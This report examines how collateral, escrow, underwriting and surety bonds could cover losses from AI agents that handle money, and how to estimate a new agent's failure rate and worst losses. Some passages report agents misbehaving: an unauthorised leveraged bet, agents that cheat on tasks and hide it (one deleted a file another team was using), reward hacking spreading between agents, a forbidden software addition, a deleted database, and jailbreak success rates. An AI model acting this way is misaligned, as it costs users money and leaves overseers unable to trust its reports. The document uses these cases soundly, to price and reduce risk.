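*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for collateral behind agents, called the Agentic Risk Standard. The standard sets out who must approve, hold and release money at each stage of a job, and it treats the operator's fee separately from the user's own funds.

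The fee is the easier part to protect. The user puts it in escrow before the work starts. An evaluator checks the result against the signed agreement, and the escrow then pays the operator or refunds the user. Escrow is enough for a job such as writing a report, where the user risks only the fee.

Escrow doesn't protect money that the agent needs before anyone can judge the result. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars but makes an unauthorised leveraged bet and loses it all. For such jobs the standard adds an underwriter, a firm that agrees to cover the loss. The underwriter estimates the risk, then quotes the user a premium and the operator an amount of collateral. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10,000. The agent makes the exchange and submits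 evidence, such as a bank receipt. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the operator forfeits collateral and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the agreed limit.

If the user declines the premium, the operator refuses to post collateral, or the underwriter rejects the job, the system cancels it unless a person on the user's side signs an override accepting the whole risk. An agent can't sign the override.

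The standard leaves the pricing method open, but the paper tests a simple one. Let M be the amount at risk and p the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. The collateral D is:

D = M / (1 + exp(−s(p − m)))

Here m is the risk at which the operator must post half of M, and s controls how steeply the requirement rises around that point. The premium covers the underwriter's expected loss on the remainder, plus a loading for its costs and profit:

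premium = p(M − D)(1 + loading)

The table applies these formulas to $10,000 with m = 0.2, s = 10 and no loading. Of the collateral schedules the paper tested, this one reduced users' losses the most. The last column shows what a clearing house's 99% coverage rule would require if a failure loses the full amount.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium without loading | Collateral under 99% coverage |
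|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,246 | $44 | $0 |
| 5% | $1,824 | $409 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 40% | $8,808 | $477 | $10,000 |

The collateral required under the coverage rule jumps once the risk passes 1%, as it did for agent C. Under the standard's formula it rises gradually, because the underwriter covers the rest. At a 5% risk, the user gets $10,000 back under either method, but under the standard $8,176 of that comes from the underwriter, which received a $409 premium. The underwriter needs about 20 such premiums to pay for one failure. The premium is lower at a 40% risk than at 20% because at 40% the operator's own collateral covers most of the loss.

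This collateral protects much better against accidents than against theft. If the operator has a 50% chance of being caught, and keeps its gain even then, $1,824 in collateral deters only gains of up to $912. It would do little to deter an operator tempted to steal the whole $10,000. The underwriter therefore has to judge the operator's honesty as well as the agent's error rate.

### What the simulation found

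Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the user's money was at risk. The typical job involved about $55, though a few were far larger, and the average chance of failure was 15%. As the collateral rose from a negligible sum to the full amount at risk, the rate at which operators agreed to take part fell from 90% to 10%. When an operator refused, the user went ahead uncovered half the time.

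With no loading, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended at −1,412. With a 10% loading, the underwriter ended at 3,419. With a 100% loading, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

The 61% figure overstates the scheme's benefit to users, because the simulation doesn't count premiums as losses to them. If the premium has no loading, users as a group pay for the underwriter's expected share of the losses themselves. They gain the operators' collateral and protection from a single ruinous loss. The underwriter's small deficit is weak evidence too, because such a premium is designed to break even on average, and any one run could end slightly above or below zero.

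Poor risk estimates did far more damage. When the underwriter missed all the true risk, it treated every job as safe, charged nothing, covered 82% of jobs, and ended at −67,483. High demand for cover can therefore signal that an underwriter is about to fail.

These failure rates and the behaviour of users and operators are assumptions, not measurements. Two of the authors work for t54.ai and one for Virtuals ACP, firms that build such systems; their co-authors include researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University and Google DeepMind. The paper identifies accurate risk estimates as the bottleneck, and these are hardest to make for an agent with no track record.

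Under these assumptions, a stricter collateral requirement can leave more users unprotected if they are free to waive it. If only 10% of operators will post full collateral and half of the other users go ahead without it, then 10% of jobs have cover, 45% proceed with none, and 45% never happen. At the $1,824 requirement, about 75% of jobs would have cover.

### RAILS and its four margin bands

RAILS, the clearing proposal published in June 2026, decides the amount of collateral together with how closely to check the work. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan start with six inputs:

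- how much authority the agent has
- how much money is at risk
- how vague the instructions are
- how hard the action is to reverse
- the agent's record
- the sensitivity of the field, such as medicine or law

The system combines these into one score, which has to rise with the risk from each input. The score places the job in one of four bands.

| Band | Checks | Settlement | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
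| Low | One automatic check | Immediate | None |
| Moderate | An automatic check and an AI judge | After a short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several independent checks | Held in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several checks and a person | Delayed | Full |

RAILS lets whoever deploys the system decide where one band ends and the next begins, and how much weight each input should have. The proposal gives a sensible list of things to consider, but two firms could follow it and demand very different amounts of collateral for the same job. Sharp boundaries also reward an operator for splitting one large job into two smaller ones just below a boundary.

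In the main worked example, a company hires a coding agent to fix a fault that charges customers twice. The fee is $1,500 and the operator posts a $500 bond, which puts the job in the moderate band. The agent fixes the fault but adds outside software that the contract forbade. RAILS estimates that removing it will cost $200, withholds that amount from the fee, and holds the $500 bond during a 24-hour appeal period.

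The fee covers the whole loss in this case, so the bond is never used. But if the agent had made the double charging worse, the bond could have been too small. One faulty change to a payment system could cost the company much more than the fee and bond combined, which total $2,000. Setting a bond as a share of the fee repeats the mistake of judging an agent's risk by its price.

### AgentCity's $376,000 stake

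Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, designed a marketplace in which agents bid for work and their human owners bear the penalties. This April 2026 proposal uses the deterrence formula with one addition. An owner caught cheating forfeits only part of the stake, so the stake has to be:

stake = possible gain / (chance of detection × share forfeited)

For a high-risk task worth $100,000, Ruan and Zhang assume that a cheating agent could take the full value, and that the system has about an 80.5% chance of catching it and would then confiscate 33% of the stake. Under these assumptions, the agent's owner must lock up about $376,000, or $1.13 million with the threefold safety margin they recommend. If the agent could take only 7.5% of the task's value, the stake would be about $28,000 before the margin.

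The stake is as large as $376,000 mainly because the system takes only a third of it from an owner found guilty. If the owner forfeited the whole stake, about $124,000 would deter equally well, and an honest owner wrongly found guilty would lose the same amount under either rule. Partial forfeiture leaves something at stake after a first offence, but it triples the amount every honest owner must post.

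The owner gets the stake back if the agent does the job honestly. Ruan and Zhang calculate that locking up the $376,000 stake for one day costs $52 at an interest rate of 5% a year, or $103 at 10%. That is modest for a $100,000 task, but the owner needs to have the $376,000 in the first place. An owner running 50 such tasks at once would need nearly $19 million.

According to the paper, this may concentrate the work among well-funded incumbents. Small owners could pool their stakes, but each would then depend on the others' honesty. The paper leaves pooling for future work. The figures come from a formula with assumed detection rates. The prototype's high-risk stake is worth about $5, too little to be a real deterrent.

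### The cost of locked capital

The cost of a bond depends on its size and how long it stays locked. In the earlier example, keeping a dollar available cost 1 cent a month. At that rate, a $10,000 bond costs $100 a month, or about $3.33 a day.

By contrast, the operator that charged $2 to renew a $10,000 supply contract would spend more than its fee on a full bond for a single day. If the user might take a month to notice that the agent renewed the wrong contract, the bond should stay in place for the month, and the operator would have to charge more than $102 to cover the bond and its other costs. Full collateral is practical for large jobs that somebody can check quickly, but much less practical for low-fee jobs whose faults surface late.

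Honest operators bear the cost of posting collateral on every job, while dishonest ones mostly worry about forfeiting it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, a larger stake makes misconduct less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive and change how much effort an operator puts into quality. A bond that prevents theft could therefore leave the user with slightly worse service.

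### Surety bonds

An operator can avoid locking up cash by buying a surety bond. A surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the user up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. Hua, Peng and colleagues point to construction and government procurement, where contractors provide performance bonds of this kind.

If a surety charged 2% a year, a $20,000 bond would cost the operator $400 a year. Locking up $20,000 in cash at 1% a month would cost $2,400 a year. The surety can charge less because it expects to pay few claims and doesn't set aside the full amount of each bond.

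Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety can normally demand its money back from the operator after compensating the user. A surety bond therefore still deters an operator with enough assets to repay, but it deters a shell company with no money much less, which is why a surety examines the operator's finances before it signs. It may also ask a new operator for cash collateral, which removes most of the saving from using a bond.

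Users also wait longer for their money with a surety than with cash in escrow, because a surety will usually investigate a claim and may dispute it. Escrowed cash is available as soon as somebody decides who was at fault. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes fixing the covered loss, the payout rule and the bond before an agent acts, and then paying from a locked fund even if the operator refuses to cooperate. That removes much of the delay, but the operator has to lock up capital, as with escrow.

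It would make sense for many operators to combine a small cash deposit, which could settle ordinary mistakes quickly, with a surety bond, which could cover the rare large ones.

### Collateral that fails with the agent

A $10,000 bond covers a $10,000 loss only if it has kept its value when the user needs it, so clearing houses prefer cash and government bonds. Proposals for agents often use digital currency instead. Ruan and Zhang also express their $376,000 stake as about 150 ether, and Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues use a reserve of one ether as their example. If ether fell by 40%, the 150-ether stake would be worth about $226,000 and would no longer deter the theft it was meant to prevent.

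An operator's own digital token is far worse collateral because the event that triggers a claim can also destroy the token's value, a problem known as wrong-way risk. Suppose an operator posts $10,000 of its token, and news of a serious fault in its agent cuts the price by 80%. A user who lost $10,000 would receive tokens worth $2,000, and the price may fall further as other users try to sell theirs. A guarantee from the operator's parent company has a similar weakness if the parent's main business is the same agent.

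The usual protection against falling prices is a haircut, which counts an asset at less than its market value. The table shows how much an operator would have to post for $10,000 to remain after each hypothetical fall.

| Collateral | Assumed fall in value | Amount to post |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the user's currency | 0% | $10,000 |
| Short-term government bonds | 1% | $10,101 |
| Ether | 40% | $16,667 |
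| The operator's own token | 80% | $50,000 |

Users should refuse the operator's own token as collateral. Even $50,000 of it may not be enough, since the token can fall to zero and no haircut can cover that loss. It is also a poor deterrent if the operator created the tokens at almost no cost.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds made of computing time or credits for running AI models. The prospect of losing these could deter an operator that needs them, but they are poor compensation. A manufacturer left with the wrong steel needs dollars, and credits with a single provider may be hard to sell just after that provider's model has failed.

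### A bond for the purchasing agent

Suppose an outside operator runs the manufacturer's agent under the earlier restrictions on suppliers and shipping, which limit the worst loss to $3,600 if they hold. The operator might also take secret commissions of 2% on the agent's $100,000 of monthly orders, or $2,000 a month. If a monthly price comparison has a 50% chance of exposing this, and the operator keeps the money even if caught, a bond of $4,000 is needed to deter it.

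The larger figure, $4,000, serves both purposes. The operator should post it in cash or short-term government bonds, and an independent firm should hold it so that the manufacturer can't use it as a threat. This would cost the operator about $40 a month, which it would probably add to its price. If a thief got around the restrictions and took the full $10,000, the collateral would leave $6,000 uncovered.

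## How well can the worst losses of a new agent be estimated?

To judge whether $4,000 of collateral is likely to run out, somebody has to estimate how often an agent fails and how much a failure costs. For a new agent, the estimate of how often it fails is poor, and the estimate of the cost is usually worse.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has placed n orders without a failure. If every order has the same chance p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run very unlikely, so statisticians rule out any p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is about:

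3 / n

After 1,000 orders without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At 400 orders a month, that rate would mean 1.2 failures a month, so an agent that normally fails about once a month could still go two and a half months without a failure.

| Clean orders | Time this agent needs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 week | 3% | 12 |
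| 1,000 | 2.5 months | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 0.03% | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 21 years | 0.003% | 0.012 |
| 300,000 | 62 years | 0.001% | 0.004 |

Counting serious faults by the month makes more sense, because one fault can spoil 30 orders in an afternoon. The firm would need 150 months, or more than 12 years, without a serious fault to show that the rate is no higher than the 2% of months assumed in the earlier examples. It would need 25 years without one to show that the rate is below 1%, where the 99% value at risk drops to zero.

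The bound also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they would notice only half, it doubles to 6/n. It applies only to orders like those the agent has already placed, so a thousand orders for bolts from one supplier are weak evidence about the agent's first order for a machine from a new supplier.

An operator with many customers can learn much faster. If 1,000 manufacturers use the same agent, it places 20,000 orders a day and could reach 300,000 clean ones in three weeks. Those orders are good evidence about faults that affect customers separately, but much weaker evidence about a fault that would affect all of them at once, because the operator has watched for only three weeks.

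### Borrowing a record from similar agents

Insurers have the same problem with a new customer, and they solve it by borrowing from the records of similar ones. American actuaries developed the method, called credibility, about a century ago for workplace accident insurance. It takes a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the agent's own failure rate + (1 − Z) × the group's rate

The weight Z is n / (n + K), so K is the number of orders at which the two rates count equally. K is large if the agents in the group are nearly identical, because the group's average then describes each of them well. If they differ widely, K is small, and the new agent's own record soon counts for more than the group's average.

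Suppose similar agents fail once in 2,000 orders on average and K is 4,000. After 1,000 orders without a failure, Z is 20%. The agent's observed failure rate is zero, so the estimate is 80% of the group's rate, or one failure in 2,500 orders. The table shows how the estimate for this same record changes with the assumptions about the group.

| Group's average | K | Estimate after 1,000 clean orders | Expected failures a month |
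|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 400 | 1 in 7,000 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 2,050 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.016 |

A tenfold change in the group's average changes the estimate tenfold, and the 1,000 clean orders do nothing to correct it.

Bayesian estimation gives a range for the failure rate as well as an average. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the agent has placed any orders, and updates it with each result. A prior equivalent to two failures in 4,000 orders has the same average and K as the second row. Its 95% upper bound is 0.12% before the agent starts work and 0.095% after 1,000 orders without a failure, compared with 0.3% from the record alone. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the prior, which is only as good as the choice of similar agents behind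 it.

### Can test scores supply the missing record?

Test results are the most obvious source for a prior. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers use performance scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when setting prices. Many of the contributors work for insurers and brokers, which would profit from a market for insuring agents, but the suggestion is reasonable when there are so few claims to learn from.

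In December 2026, the AI testing firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a wide public comparison of agents' conduct. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

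Cheating rates differ nearly 80-fold between models, so an average over all agents would be a poor prior for any one of them. Averaging over a single developer's models doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

The manufacturer can't use these rates directly, because a test of cheating needs tasks in which cheating is possible, and few orders for parts offer a tempting shortcut. To get from a cheating rate to a loss rate, it needs two more numbers:

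losses a month = chances to cheat × cheating rate × share of cheats that cost money

Suppose two of the 400 monthly orders offer a shortcut, and a tenth of cheats cost the firm money. An agent that cheats on 4.1% of such orders would then cause a loss about once in ten years, and one that cheats on 62.8% would cause one about every eight months. This is a strong reason to choose the first model, but the ten-year figure is only a rough estimate. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which by itself means a loss could occur anywhere from once in about 5 years to once in 35. The number of orders that offer a shortcut and the share of cheats that cost money are both guesses.

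A test's result also depends on how hard someone looks for cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. His own study examined each of 1,518 runs by 22 models individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successes under the basic instructions. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an insurer that relied on the 0.3% would have been badly misled. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating on average, and the strictest cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but such instructions made cheating more common in four models.

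An agent's surroundings can also change its failure rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect persisted when agents got a new problem and an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A failure rate measured on isolated agents may therefore be far too low for an agent that reads other agents' work.

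### Right once and right every time

Most ability tests measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, but a purchasing agent has to succeed 20 times a day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related questions.

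Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time, but 20 in a row only 54% of the time. An agent that gave 20 such answers a day would therefore make at least one mistake on nearly half of its working days.

The manufacturer shouldn't expect its agent to be that bad. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the scores don't describe routine office work. But errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for purchasing because many agents read scanned invoices and screenshots of web pages.

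### How bad could one failure be?

Estimating the worst losses requires knowing how severe incidents are, as well as how often they happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public complaints, gives a rough idea of severity. Of its 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, 79% describe negligible damage or a minor loss that the user could recover. Another 17% involve a real cost to recover, and 3.4% involve irreversible or critical harm. An AI classifier sorted the reports, nobody has verified the incidents, and the ratings aren't in dollars. Khan's catalogue gives some dollar figures, but a single overrun dominates them.

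Records like these, with many small losses and a few that outweigh all the rest, are typical of a heavy-tailed distribution. The average of past losses is then a poor guide, because it depends mainly on whether the sample happens to include a very large loss.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. It sets aside the ordinary losses and studies only those above a high threshold. Its central result is that, for a very wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high enough threshold follow nearly the same curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. If X is the loss, u the threshold and y an amount above it:

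P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. If it is zero, they thin out quickly, in the way that waiting times do. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large losses behave like a Pareto distribution with exponent a = 1/ξ:

P(X > x) = (u/x)^a

Of the losses above a $1,000 threshold, one in 100 exceeds $10,000 if a = 2, and one in 13 does if a = 1.1.

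The exponent a also determines how far the worst losses exceed the value at risk. For a Pareto tail, expected shortfall divided by value at risk is a / (a − 1). The table applies this ratio to a value at risk of $10,000.

| Exponent a | Expected shortfall ÷ value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | $30,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | $110,000 |
| 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite |

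For the normal distribution in the earlier margin example, the ratio at the 99% level was only about 1.15. When the expected shortfall is infinite, the average of the worst losses never settles down as data accumulate, because sooner or later a new loss is big enough to move it. In practice something caps the loss, such as the firm's bank balance, so the average is finite but depends mostly on the size of that cap.

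The size of the expected shortfall relative to the value at risk therefore depends on a, which is very hard to measure. The usual method is to take the k largest losses and estimate a from how far they spread out above the threshold. The standard error is about a/√k. With 25 large losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the expected shortfall could be a little less than twice the value at risk or it could be infinite. Even 25 large losses is optimistic, because an agent with a serious fault in 2% of months would take more than a century, on average, to produce that many.

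Chen, who proposed pricing each of an agent's actions against a reserve, avoids assuming any shape for the tail by using conformal prediction, which ranks the errors of past estimates and sets a safety margin near the top of the ranking. To keep the chance of an underestimate at 0.25%, the level in the earlier example of 20 actions, the basic form of the method needs at least 399 comparable past cases. That many can be collected for refunds. But the method doesn't estimate how large the loss would be in the remaining 0.25% of cases, which is the main question for a rare and ruinous fault.

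### Banks tried this and gave up

Operational risk is the closest thing in banking to the risk from an agent. It covers losses from failed systems and processes, staff mistakes, fraud and lawsuits. The Basel II international rules, published in 2004, let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against it, as long as the capital would cover the losses in 99.9% of years. Banks normally used at least five years of their own losses and added other banks' losses and experts' scenarios.

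A typical model simulated the number of losses in a year and the size of each. Suppose a bank has 25 losses a year above $20,000 and wants to estimate the annual total that it will exceed in only one year in 1,000. That total is roughly the largest of the 25,000 losses it would have in 1,000 years, and five years of records contain only 125. If the tail is Pareto with an exponent of 1.5, the estimate is about $17 million. But 125 losses are too few to distinguish an exponent of 1.5 from 1.24 or 1.76, which would give $70 million and $6 million, so two competent teams could use the same data and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

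In March 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the rules, proposed abolishing these models, and it confirmed the decision in December 2017. It said the approach was too complex, and that banks' modelling practices varied so much that nobody could compare the results, which had eroded confidence in banks' reported capital. The replacement is one formula for all banks, based on the size of a bank's business, measured mainly by its income. National supervisors can choose whether to adjust the result for the bank's average losses over the past ten years.

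The formula is cruder than a good model would be. Two banks of the same size may have to hold similar capital even if one has much better controls, which weakens the incentive to improve controls. The Committee accepted this to get figures that outsiders could check and compare.

Internal models suit agents even less than they suited banks, because large banks had thousands of recorded losses and shared databases of other banks' losses, while operators of agents have very little of either. If each operator calculated its own collateral from its own model of rare losses, users would probably find the results as hard to compare as the banks' were, and operators would have a reason to choose the model that gave the smallest amount.

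### The model changes and attackers adapt

A bank's processes change slowly, but an operator can replace an agent's model overnight, and much of the evidence from the old model then loses its value. Suppose the manufacturer's operator changes models every four months and the firm treats each one as new. The firm never sees more than 1,600 clean orders from any one model, so the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 0.19%, or 0.75 failures a month. The firm could use part of the old record as a prior, but the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests it should be cautious about how much.

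Trout and colleagues expect conventional actuarial models to lag behind for this reason. They note that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from agents that did shorter tasks. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing invented refund policies in 2022 and wrongful death cases in 2025. This second argument is weaker, because the largest loss on record tends to grow as more people use a technology, even if the risk from each use stays the same, and because neither example involves an agent spending money.

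Attackers cause a different problem because they can keep trying until something works. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of AI models, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, repetition would have the following effect.

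| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.3% | At 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 20 | 6% | 91% |
| 100 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Real attackers may do better than this, since they learn from their failures and share what works. The contest didn't test purchasing agents, and an operator can block a sender who keeps probing. Still, while a 0.3% success rate would be reassuring for an accidental fault, someone who can send 1,000 invoices could expect about three to succeed at that rate.

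A model may also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The manufacturer needs both scores, because a careless agent and a hijacked one lose money in different ways.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Operators already have a log, known as a trace, of each agent run. Most runs end without a loss, but some traces show riskier behaviour than others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate expected insurance claims from these traces, called trace-economic underwriting.

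Each price covers one customer, one task and one trace. Software first sorts each logged action into a class such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on five factors: how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly a loss could be traced back to it. Irreversibility multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing gets a risk score of zero however uncertain the agent was. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1.

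The software combines the scores into one figure for the whole trace, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the worst ones. A formula with two adjustable numbers converts this figure into a probability of loss. The expected claim equals this probability multiplied by the likely size of the loss, after applying the policy's deductible and limit and a discount where the cause is in doubt.

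In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a live customer database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions only read or test things and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and converting the database scores 0.621. The combined score gives a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium, which includes a charge for the worst cases, is $12,324.

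These figures are sensitive to details. The example counts only the worst action in the 40% part, but the paper's main loss model uses the worst fifth of actions, which here means two. That change alone would cut the chance of loss to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. Either way, few customers would pay thousands of dollars to insure one such task when a review costs about $80, the paper's figure for a software firm. The more useful result is that the system could stop the agent just before it touched the database.

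### How good are the prices?

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for all customers of the same AI product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

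That is a large improvement, but the simulation made it easy to achieve. The simulated customers' assets ranged from $2,000 to $250,000 on average, so any method that accounted for customer size would beat a flat price. The researchers also generated each trace from the true chance of failure with a little noise added, so the traces were guaranteed to be informative.

Failures were much harder to predict from real traces. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the risk score reached an AUC of 0.637. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the same sequences of actions reached only 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can check how it was produced. That's a fair reason for an insurer, but the weak results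 from both methods suggest that these logs contain limited warning of failure.

The method did better at preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding traces, it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. The whole reduction came from reviewing, isolating or stopping risky actions, since charging an accurate premium doesn't prevent losses. The method intervened in 18.8% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers gave about the same protection but flagged 51.3% of tasks. A simple rule against dangerous tools intervened in 25.7%, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases was still about $5,000.

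The actions in this test were real, but the researchers' rules assigned a hypothetical dollar loss to each trace, using public incidents as a guide to scale. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they fully agreed with the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly agreed in the rest. The paper presents the results as evidence about which policies work better and warns against using them as insurance rates.

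### Why the agent needs a narrow job

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much data such pricing requires. Let d be the number of features that describe a trace, B the largest possible claim, R a bound on the size of the features, and Δ the improvement in squared pricing error that perfect use of the traces would bring. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of past tasks needed before trace prices reliably beat flat ones is:

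n ≈ B⁴R⁴d / Δ²

An agent with a defined role has a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a maximum trace length, which together keep d finite. Nobody can limit d for a general-purpose agent that may do anything its user thinks of, so no amount of past data is certain to be enough to estimate its worst losses. An insurer could still reduce the agent's behaviour to a few features, but then neither the customer nor a claims adjuster could tell which activities the premium covered.

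"Reorder listed parts from these ten suppliers" would qualify as a defined role for the manufacturer's agent. "Handle our purchasing" probably wouldn't.

Under the formula, doubling the largest possible claim raises the data requirement 16-fold if the ordinary differences between customers stay the same. Enormous losses therefore make pricing harder even when they hardly ever happen, and limiting the claim makes it much easier. The theorem assumes that tasks are independent and come from an unchanging source. A new model version breaks the second assumption, so the formula probably understates how much data a real insurer would need.

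### A cap replaces the severity estimate

The best way to deal with this uncertainty is to have a payment firm enforce a cap, because then nobody has to know how heavy the tail beyond it would have been. The table shows the average loss per fault, assuming that every fault costs at least $1,000 and that larger losses follow a Pareto tail.

| Exponent a | With a $10,000 cap | With a $1 million cap | With no cap |
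|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,900 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1.1 | $3,060 | $5,990 | $11,000 |
| 0.7 | $4,320 | $24,100 | Infinite |

Without a cap, the estimate ranges from $2,000 to infinity, depending on an exponent that nobody can measure. With a $10,000 cap, it ranges from $1,900 to $4,320, which is narrow enough for most decisions. A cautious firm can assume that every fault costs the full $10,000. Banks cannot do this for operational risk, because nobody can cap the losses from a lawsuit or a rogue trader in advance.

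A cap doesn't help estimate how often serious faults occur. After a year without one, the manufacturer can rule out only rates above about one every four months. At $10,000 a fault, that rate would mean average losses of $2,500 a month, compared with at most $200 if the true rate is 2% a month. The firm can tolerate this uncertainty if it could survive one or two such losses. An operator or insurer that covers thousands of agents is in a harder position, because the agents' capped losses could all occur on the same day.

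A spending cap also doesn't limit harm that involves no payment, such as when Replit's agent deleted a database. If the manufacturer's agent can also edit stock records or email design drawings to suppliers, the column with no cap still applies. Removing that access will usually be easier than estimating what its misuse would cost.

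## Who should pay when the collateral runs out?

After a $10,000 theft, the operator's collateral would leave $6,000 uncovered, and the manufacturer would bear that loss unless someone had agreed beforehand to pay it. Clearing houses decide who pays before any member defaults. Their rules set the order in which different parties' money is used to cover losses, which the industry calls the default waterfall.

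### A $100 million loss, layer by layer

Suppose a member defaults, and closing its positions costs the clearing house $100 million.

| Loss layer | Amount | Loss still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's initial margin | $60 million | $40 million |
| The defaulter's contribution to the default fund | $10 million | $30 million |
| The clearing house's own capital | $5 million | $25 million |
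| Other members' contributions to the default fund | $25 million | $0 |

The defaulter's own money covers 70% of the loss, and members who did nothing wrong cover a quarter of it.

If the loss were $130 million, these layers would leave $30 million unpaid, and the clearing house would ask the surviving members for more. Its rules normally cap these extra payments, often at one or two times what each member had already put into the fund. If the cap were equal to what they had already put in, the members would pay another $25 million, leaving $5 million unpaid.

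The clearing house could then take the rest from members whose positions had gained. If it owed them $50 million that day, it would pay $45 million, so each would get 90 cents on the dollar. If that failed, it could cancel contracts and pay out their value at a recent price. Members would then lose any hedge those contracts had provided.

### How large must the default fund be?

The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which set the 99% standard for margin, also require a clearing house to be able to survive the default of the member that would cause the largest loss in "extreme but plausible" market conditions. A clearing house that clears complex products or matters to the financial system in several countries must be able to survive the default of two members. New Zealand's version of the rule, reproduced on regalert.today, counts each member together with its affiliates,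 so a bank can't look smaller by trading through several subsidiaries.

To apply the rule, the clearing house simulates a crisis, estimates what it would lose on each member's positions and subtracts the margin that member has posted. In this example, member A is the firm that defaulted above.

| Member | Loss in the simulated crisis | Margin | Uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
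| B | $70 million | $48 million | $22 million |
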